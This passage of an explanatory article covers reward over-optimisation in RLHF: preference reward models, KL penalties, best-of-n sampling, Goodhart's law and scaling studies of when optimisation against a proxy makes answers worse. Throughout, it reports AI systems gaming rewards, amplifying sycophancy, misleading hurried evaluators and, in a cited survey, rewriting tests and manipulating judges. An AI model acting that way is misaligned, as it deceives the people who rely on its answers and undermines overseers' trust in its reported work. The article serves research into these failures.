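# Reward over-optimisation in scientific reasoning: why training on human preferences can drift away from correctness

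## What does a preference reward measure?

Reward over-optimisation happens when training a machine-learning model keeps raising a score while the quality that the score stands for gets worse. It is a risk for anyone who trains a language model on a measurable substitute for what they want, and the best-known substitute is human preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF helped to turn programs that only continue a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. But it checks answers against the facts only to the extent that the people comparing them do. Their checking matters a great deal in science, where a wrong answer can be very well written.

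### Why ask people to compare?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, so it needs a number for every attempt. Video games provide one as the score, but few other goals do. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip but saw no clear way to write a formula that would reward one. Since a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform or program it, they had people watch pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average pair, and new behaviours such as the flip needed about an hour of feedback. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning what people wanted.

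Written language poses the same difficulty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The standard automatic metric, ROUGE, measures how far a summary's wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. On the output of an early model, it agreed with the labellers, the paid workers who judged the summaries, about 57 per cent of the time. On the output of a better model, it agreed with them about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A score learned from human comparisons did better, agreeing 62 per cent of the time.

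A derivation is harder to judge by looking at it than a backflip or a summary. A backflip that looks right nearly always is right, and a labeller comparing two summaries can check them against the original post.

### From a comparison to a score

Suppose a student asks a model how friction changes the frequency of a weight bouncing on a spring. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution over possible answers, so developers can sample it twice and get two different replies. Answer A defines every symbol, sets out the algebra under headings and ends with the frequency ω = √(k/m + b²/4m²), where k is the stiffness of the spring, m is the mass and b is the strength of the friction. Answer B is four cramped lines ending in ω = √(k/m − b²/4m²). B is correct because friction slows the oscillation, while A has a sign error in its algebra. A labeller who has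 a few minutes and does not redo the algebra picks A because it is better presented.

The dataset records the question, the two answers and which answer the labeller preferred. The record is the same whether the labeller checked some of the steps, liked the headings or guessed. Some projects also ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but they usually reduce this to a simple choice of one answer over the other before training, according to Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert also stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect, because the labeller picks the better of the answers on offer and all of them may be wrong.

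A reward model turns many thousands of such marks into a score. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number for a question and its answer. To fit it, developers rely on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to choices:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by one point, a labeller has a 73 per cent chance of picking it, and if A leads by two points, the chance is 88 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected).

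If seven labellers in ten choose A, the best-fitting lead of A's score over B's is log(7/3), or about 0.85. This lead measures A's popularity relative to B's on a logarithmic scale, and the lost minus sign affects it only through the labellers who noticed the error. No particular score stands for "correct", because the predictions depend only on differences between scores and stay the same if every score rises by the same amount.

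*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3 and which became the template for later projects. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked sampled answers, between four and nine at a time, for a dataset of some 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Any two labellers agreed 72.6 per cent of the time. The reward models did about as well as a fellow labeller would, predicting the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy and those of unfamiliar labellers with 69.6 per cent. But this accuracy measures agreement with labellers, so a reward model that scored A above B in the spring example would get credit for it.

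### Raising the score

Once developers have a reward model, they can continue training for a while without labellers. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something else.

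Left to itself, the policy could drift into kinds of text that no labeller ever saw, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore charge it for distance. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the answers that the policy now writes, of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy as it is and π₀ the policy as it started. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it used to be adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the average, weighted by how often it now occurs. Training then maximises

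proxy reward − β × KL divergence

and the developers choose β, the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those from which the reward model learned.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This is still optimisation, because the selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tried both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and warn against using KL divergence to compare them. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence for a similar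 effect, and a policy can also move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward. KL divergence is still a good measure of optimisation within a single method.

A limit on KL divergence does little to prevent answer A, because the policy already wrote A before this training began. If half of its original answers to the spring question looked like A, then a policy that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, from the original policy.

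### Correctness, approval and the learned score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives symbols to the three quantities discussed so far. R* is what the developers really want, which for a scientific question is correctness, meaning that the answer is true or valid whatever any judge thinks of it. Experimenters need some way to establish it, such as a panel of experts without a time limit or a full set of tests for a program. R^human is the approval of a particular person with limited time. The evaluators in this study had three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a program. R^train is the cheap automatic imitation of that approval, usually a reward model.

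A reward model's learned score can differ from human approval, and we might call this difference the modelling gap. Stiennon and colleagues tested for it using summaries that labellers had improved with small edits, some of which made the summary shorter. A separate group of people preferred the shorter, improved version 76.4 per cent of the time. The larger reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6 per cent of the time, because the model was more biased towards length than the labellers were. More data and bigger models narrow the gap slowly. Each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 per cent, and each doubling of its size raised it by about 1.8 per cent.

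The judgement gap is the difference between what people approve and what is correct. People in a hurry take shortcuts and miss subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Managing labellers carefully helps to a degree. In a 2019 summarisation project by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, after which labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, at least as often as researchers agreed with one another. But agreement with researchers doesn't guarantee correctness, because researchers can also miss errors such as a dropped minus sign.

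It matters which gap is responsible, because closing one may leave the other unchanged. A perfect reward model, fitted to unlimited comparisons by the same hurried labellers, would have no modelling gap, but it would still score answer A above answer B.

### What preferences do well

Many requests involve no judgement gap. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is correct or incorrect, so comparing them is mostly a matter of which one people like better.

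After such training, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that labellers preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Some of the improvement was in accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Labellers can check such answers against the source, so it makes sense that their preferences carried a good deal of information about truth.

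Preference labels carry less information about correctness when labellers have other priorities. When labellers produced training data for InstructGPT, they put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting model's behaviour reflects the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

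### Over-optimisation and overfitting

Early in training, the proxy reward and the true objective tend to rise together. A policy that learns to answer the question asked, define its symbols and finish its algebra will earn more reward and also get more physics right. Once these easy improvements run out, headings and confident commentary may still raise the reward. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true objective falls, an instance of Goodhart's law from economics. Reward hacking, a closely related term, means raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better.

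Studies differ in what they treat as the true objective. Stiennon and colleagues used their labellers' preferences. As optimisation continued, the labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until a high score from the reward model was a sign of a bad summary. This was the modelling gap, since the labellers themselves could see the decline. Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large reward model, known as the gold reward, which does not measure truth either. If the true objective is correctness, a policy can over-optimise while human approval is still rising, and a survey of user satisfaction would not reveal it.

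Overfitting is a different fault, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on fresh examples of the same task. Developers can detect it by testing the model on examples held back from training. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy does get better at earning the proxy reward, but that reward was never quite the right measure. Scores from the same reward model may well keep rising, even on fresh prompts. Developers need another measure to see the decline, such as new human judgements or, for the spring question, somebody redoing the algebra.

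### Rewards beside human preference

As of 2026, human preference is one of several sources of reward. A language model, called an LLM judge, often does the comparing in place of a person. Lambert's textbook offers a rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, whereas a model's are consistent but biased in ways that training passes on. "Little bias" is relative, since the textbook also describes how human preference data can teach a model to flatter and ramble.

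A rubric splits the judgement into a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and an LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each of them. For the spring question, one criterion might be that the answer gives a lower frequency with friction than without. Rubrics make the reward easier to understand and control, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that they depend heavily on the quality of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that a rubric is still a proxy.

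When a program can check the result, developers can reward a model without relying on opinion. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when the model matches a known answer or writes code that passes its tests, and it has worked very well in mathematics and programming. Developers tend to combine it with older preference-based methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 3 models on about a million preference pairs and then on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek used both kinds of reward in the last stage of training its reasoning model R1. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes work in which verifiable rewards for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better together than either did alone. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*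 (2026), preference models apply almost anywhere but are opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a machine can check. A checker with the right formula for the spring would reject answer A regardless of its headings, but someone has to supply that formula first.

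## Why can a mostly accurate reward make answers worse?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward model scores a model's answers to a physics question. Half of the answers are correct and plainly written, and they score 1. Another 45 per cent are obviously wrong and score 0. The last 5 per cent are wrong but sound authoritative, like the well-presented answer to the spring question, and they score 2. Given one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random, the reward model scores the correct one higher 90 per cent of the time, because nine in ten of the wrong answers are obviously wrong.

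Suppose the model is now trained to maximise the proxy reward, which is the score, minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. Ideally, the trained model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from this result. The strength of the optimisation is 1/β. A smaller β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the original policy, so the score counts more.

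| Strength | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong but authoritative | Mean score | Correct–wrong pairs ranked properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.60 | 90% |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 0.96 | 55% |
| 2 | 54% | 7% | 40% | 1.33 | 14% |
| 3 | 33% | 1% | 66% | 1.64 | 2% |

Accuracy rises and then collapses, while the mean score climbs throughout. An answer becomes more common only while its score is above the current average. Correct answers score 1 and the average starts at 0.6, so at first they replace plainly wrong ones. At a strength of about 1.1, the average reaches 1 and accuracy peaks at 62.5 per cent. Beyond that, correct answers score below average, and authoritative but wrong answers replace them. At a strength of 2.2, accuracy is back to its starting level.

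The reward model does not change during training, but the policy's answers do. It is 90 per cent accurate on the original policy's answers and far less accurate on the mixture that training produces. A small change in the policy is enough to cause this, since the KL divergence at strength 3 is only 1.5 nats. Best-of-n sampling has the same problem. It returns a correct answer when the n draws include at least one correct answer and no authoritative answers, which happens 77 per cent of the time for n = 4 but only 44 per cent for n = 16.

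The size of the scores matters as well as their order. If the authoritative answers scored 4 instead of 2, the reward model would rank every pair exactly as before, but accuracy at strength 1 would fall from 62 to 30 per cent. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that two reward models can rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies. A test of ranking accuracy therefore may not show whether a reward is safe to optimise.

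The arithmetic is the same whether the authoritative answers owe their high scores to a judgement gap or to a modelling gap.

### Goodhart's law and its four types

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise.

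Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. If a laboratory screens thousands of compounds with a noisy test and picks the one with the highest reading, that compound is probably good. Measurement error probably also raised its reading, so a second test tends to give a lower one.

In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at the extremes. Warming an enzyme speeds up its reaction, but enough heat destroys the enzyme. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give an example from reward models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. They saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would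 have been better.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Careful scientists tend to report error bars, so papers with error bars tend to be more reliable, but adding error bars to a careless analysis does not make it more reliable.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone or something deliberately games the proxy. For example, if a journal accepts only results with a p-value below 0.05, an author can keep trying new analyses until one passes. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists rewriting tests and manipulating judges among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

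### Why noise alone does not cause a decline

The regressional type has an exact formula, which Gao and colleagues prove. Let X be an answer's true quality and let the proxy reward be X + Z, where Z is random error that has nothing to do with X. If both follow a normal distribution, the average quality of answers with proxy reward s is

E[X | proxy = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

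E means the average and Var means the variance, a measure of spread. Under the formula, any gain in proxy reward is split between quality and error in proportion to their variances. If quality has three times the variance of the error, a gain of four points in proxy reward includes three points of quality on average. If the error has nine times the variance of quality, a gain of ten points includes only one point of quality on average.

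This kind of noise makes optimisation less efficient, but it doesn't make answers worse on average. The fraction in the formula is always positive, so a higher proxy reward always goes with higher average quality. Gao and colleagues saw their gold reward fall as the proxy rose, so either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or another type of Goodhart effect was involved. They attributed most of the decline to the extremal type.

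The three-answer example breaks the assumption of independence. Its reward model scores the plain answers correctly and overrates only wrong answers. Average correctness rises from 0 per cent among answers that score 0 to 100 per cent among those that score 1, then falls to 0 per cent among those that score 2, so no formula with a constant positive slope can describe it.

### Is any imperfect reward safe to maximise?

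In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxy rewards that could never mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their main theorem shows that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance.

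Even a reward that scores every correct answer above every wrong one can fail this standard. Suppose authoritative wrong answers in the example scored 0.9 instead of 2. A policy that is correct half the time and plainly wrong otherwise would average 0.5, while a less accurate policy, correct 40 per cent of the time and authoritatively wrong otherwise, would average 0.94.

But training on this reward would only raise accuracy if it followed the reweighting rule, because correct answers now have the highest score and so are always above average. The theorem is about whether any bad pair of policies exists, not whether training would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating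 any policy trained on one before deploying it.

The theorem has an exception for finite sets of policies, where there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still gives some guidance. A developer choosing among a handful of finished models has a finite set, but their reward model may still be hackable. Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not make the exception apply, because there are still infinitely many of them, with every small variation in between.

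Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that a proxy that leaves out something of value can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their conditions, as Skalse and colleagues describe them, include that each good thing brings diminishing returns and takes more and more resources to increase. For example, if a writer with limited time earns marks for clarity and completeness but not for correctness, checking the algebra takes time away from work that earns marks. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) presents a similar model and finds a condition under which a proxy can be catastrophic even though it depends on everything of value. Adding a criterion for correctness is therefore not enough to make a reward safe.

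Wang and colleagues describe the problem as compression. A reward reduces many qualities to a single number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can get the same score. They present this as a hypothesis that unites many observed failures, not as a theorem.

### Where the two objectives part

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They study decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which its average value rises.

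If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves directly towards higher proxy reward will at first gain true reward too. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid, where the frequency of some action is zero and can't fall further. The policy then has to move along the face, which may reduce the true reward. The smaller the original angle, the lower this risk.

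For the three kinds of answer, the solid is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same kind of answer, and one edge contains the policies that never give a plainly wrong answer. Once training reaches that edge, it can raise the score only by replacing correct answers with wrong ones that sound authoritative.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a reversal happens in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. This percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, and is weak evidence of how often the reversal would happen in a language model.

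The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop training. If developers know the largest possible angle between the two rewards, they can stop before any true reward within that angle starts to fall. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If the assumed angle is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. Developers could estimate the angle for scientific answers by having experts judge a sample, but they would also need to track the policy's position in a space with very many dimensions.

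*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies in practice. For example, a traffic planner might reward high average speed because, with ordinary drivers, faster traffic means shorter journeys. In a simulation, self-driving cars trained on this reward learned to block the on-ramps to a motorway, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

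Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the original policy's behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the original policy. In the three-answer example, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.69, which looks fairly high. Accuracy starts to fall at strength 1.1, but reward hacking begins only at 2.2, when accuracy drops below its initial 50 per cent.

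They prove a lower limit on what training achieves:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations under the original policy, and r is the correlation. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old probability, averaged over the new policy's answers, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² grows much faster than KL when a rare answer becomes common.

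The limit is informative in the three-answer example. At strength 1 it guarantees that accuracy improves by at least 9.9 percentage points, and the actual improvement is 12.4. At strength 2 it guarantees an improvement of at least 3.6 points. At strength 3 it allows a loss of up to 18 points, and accuracy falls by 17. Using the formula for correctness requires someone to check a sample of the original answers, because r depends on the true reward. The result also does not guarantee that training can improve anything, since the right-hand side is sometimes negative for every policy that differs from the original.

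In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, the proxy initially correlated with the true reward, but training on it without restraint drove the true reward below its starting level. In the RLHF environment, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. However, the "true" reward in that environment was a larger reward model, and the researchers found that a policy could hack this model too if optimised against it hard enough.

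None of these theorems gives the turning point for a particular language model. Gao and colleagues looked for it by fitting curves to experiments, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates it to the amount of preference data.

### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that keeping a policy close to its starting point can fail to make a flawed reward safe to use when the reward's errors have a heavy tail. This means that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

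Suppose that one original answer in a billion is gibberish with a score above 1,000. A new policy gives such answers one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its mean score is at least about one point higher, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.013 nats, and its accuracy has changed by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Now suppose that one answer in a billion billion is gibberish with a score above a million, and that the policy gives such answers one time in a million. The mean score rises by as much as before, but the KL divergence is below 0.00003 nats. If the reward's errors have a heavy tail, a policy can always exploit a rarer and larger error, so the proxy reward can become arbitrarily high while the KL divergence approaches zero and the answers get no better.

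This cannot happen with light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and also independent of true quality, reducing the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. The theorem assumes that quality has no upper limit, but accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Reward error that is not independent of quality can stop optimisation from improving answers, even if the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which such an error is large only for mediocre answers. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and further optimisation cannot raise quality above mediocre.

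El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the effect of over-optimising. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart, despite its name, is closer to the weak form, because the policy ends up no better than it began.

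To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked approximately normally distributed, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point. These reward models seem to have light tails, although a more powerful search might find exceptions.

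So heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that error and quality are dependent, meaning that the features that earn undeserved reward may also make answers worse. The three-answer example works this way. Kwa and colleagues also say that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### How training amplifies a bias

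The errors that matter most for science may be slight preferences that many labellers share, such as a preference for answers that agree with the user. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false, as when a student insists that friction raises the spring's frequency and the model agrees. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

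A slight preference can grow during training. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, and labellers choose the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. The best-fitting reward model scores it log(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than the other. Under the reweighting rule, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5. At strength 1, the policy gives that answer 60 per cent of the time, as often as labellers chose it. At strength 5 it does so 88 per cent of the time, and at strength 10, 98 per cent. A reward model that matches the labellers' preferences perfectly can therefore produce a policy far more one-sided than they are.

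Shapira and colleagues prove a general version. For any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, the change in its frequency is

Cov(behaviour, exp(strength × score)) / average of exp(strength × score)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two go together among the original policy's answers. With gentle optimisation, it is enough to compare mean scores: if the answers that agree have a higher mean score than those that correct the user, agreement becomes more common. With stronger optimisation the exponential gives more and more weight to the top scores, and a few rare answers can reverse the direction. This happens in the three-answer example, where wrong answers have a mean score of only 0.2 but overtake the correct ones at strength 2.2.

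The formula also shows that if the original policy nearly always corrects a particular mistake, the shift is close to zero at moderate strength, because there are few agreeable answers to amplify. The bias can grow more on questions where the policy sometimes corrects the mistake and sometimes agrees with it. A similar formula holds for best-of-n sampling, but it uses an answer's rank among the original policy's scores instead of the exponential.

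Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common but not universal, and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested. Their exact formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates, so it predicts the direction of the drift better than the amount of sycophancy in any particular assistant.

Collecting more labels averages out independent errors, but not biases that labellers share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that shared working conditions can produce such biases, and that the usual quality control, which looks for disagreement between labellers, will not catch them. No one has yet measured how large the effect is in real systems.

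Correcting a known bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The experiment used one small model, with four training runs for each setting, and does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

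Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the evaluators know the true reward of every answer in the set. Developers have to examine what the policy writes after training to tell the difference.

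## How much optimisation is too much?

To find the turning point for a particular language model, researchers have to measure the true objective at many levels of optimisation. This is expensive with human judges, because neighbouring levels differ only slightly and each measurement takes many labels. Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by taking all their labels from a gold reward model.

### A model in place of the labellers

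The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already been trained to imitate InstructGPT's example answers. It generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer in each pair with the higher gold reward counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers set aside 10,000 of them for testing.

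They trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000 comparisons. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model, much as a real reward model is simpler than the people whose choices it imitates. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n sampling and once with reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. The main reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the policy was not penalised for moving away from its starting point.

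The gold reward is scaled so that the starting policy's answers have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average answer from a policy with a gold reward of 1 scores higher than about 84 per cent of the starting policy's answers.

The labels in this experiment are cleaner than real ones, because the gold model's judgements are always consistent. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. For part of the work, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to match about how often human labellers disagree. They saw the same general pattern, with the gold reward rising and then falling.

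### Two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the pattern with two formulas. Both use a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. To see why the square root is a natural choice, suppose that answers' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and that training shifts the whole distribution up by s. The KL divergence is then s²/2, so doubling the improvement quadruples the KL divergence but only doubles d, because s = √2 × d.

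For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward R follows

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive numbers that the researchers fitted to each experiment. (This β is unrelated to the penalty on KL divergence that developers set in training.) The first part, α × d, is a gain proportional to distance. The second part is a loss that eventually grows faster than distance.

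The researchers did not derive either formula from a theory; they tried several curves and kept the ones that worked. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for policies that have barely moved. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version was substantially worse at extrapolating. They also tried a power of d in place of the logarithm, but the best fits had a small exponent, which makes the curve look much like a logarithm. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which rises almost linearly with d.

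The best-of-n formula extrapolated well beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues settled on it when they had only seen data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the gold reward stayed close to the predicted curve. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated well from the early part of a run to the later part, but this is weaker evidence because they had already seen the later parts when they chose the formula.

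### Where the peak lies

The gold reward peaks where a small further step neither adds to it nor takes anything away. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β

The gold reward there is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β − β log d, which is zero at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is β × d.

Take best-of-n with the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats.

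| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Sixteen draws give 90 per cent of the best possible result, and going on to 147 adds only a tenth of a point. Overshooting does little harm at first, since a thousand draws lose about 5 per cent of the benefit. At 60,000 draws a third of it is gone, and it would take about 24 million to bring the gold reward back to zero. With coefficients like these, a developer who uses best-of-n will usually run out of computing power before doing serious damage.

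Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can keep moving away from its starting point for as long as training continues. *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in OpenAI's early experiments on tasks such as summarisation, training could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall.

The position of the peak is also more sensitive to the fitted coefficients in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, because it depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula puts the peak at 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Lowering β by a fifth, to 0.4, moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gold reward to 1.79. The same change in the best-of-n formula would raise the KL divergence at the peak by a little over half. A modest error in a fitted coefficient can therefore put the estimated stopping point far from the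 true peak.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave quite differently. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy reward was a sponge, which had a gold reward of 0.48. From a hundred draws to a thousand, the top answer was a muddled description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At 30,000 draws, the top answer was a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55.

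### Bigger reward models, more labels, bigger policies

In best-of-n sampling, α and β both change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β changed. Larger reward models have a smaller β, so the gold reward peaks later and higher. Because the trend is smooth, Gao and colleagues could use it to predict the peak for a given size of reward model.

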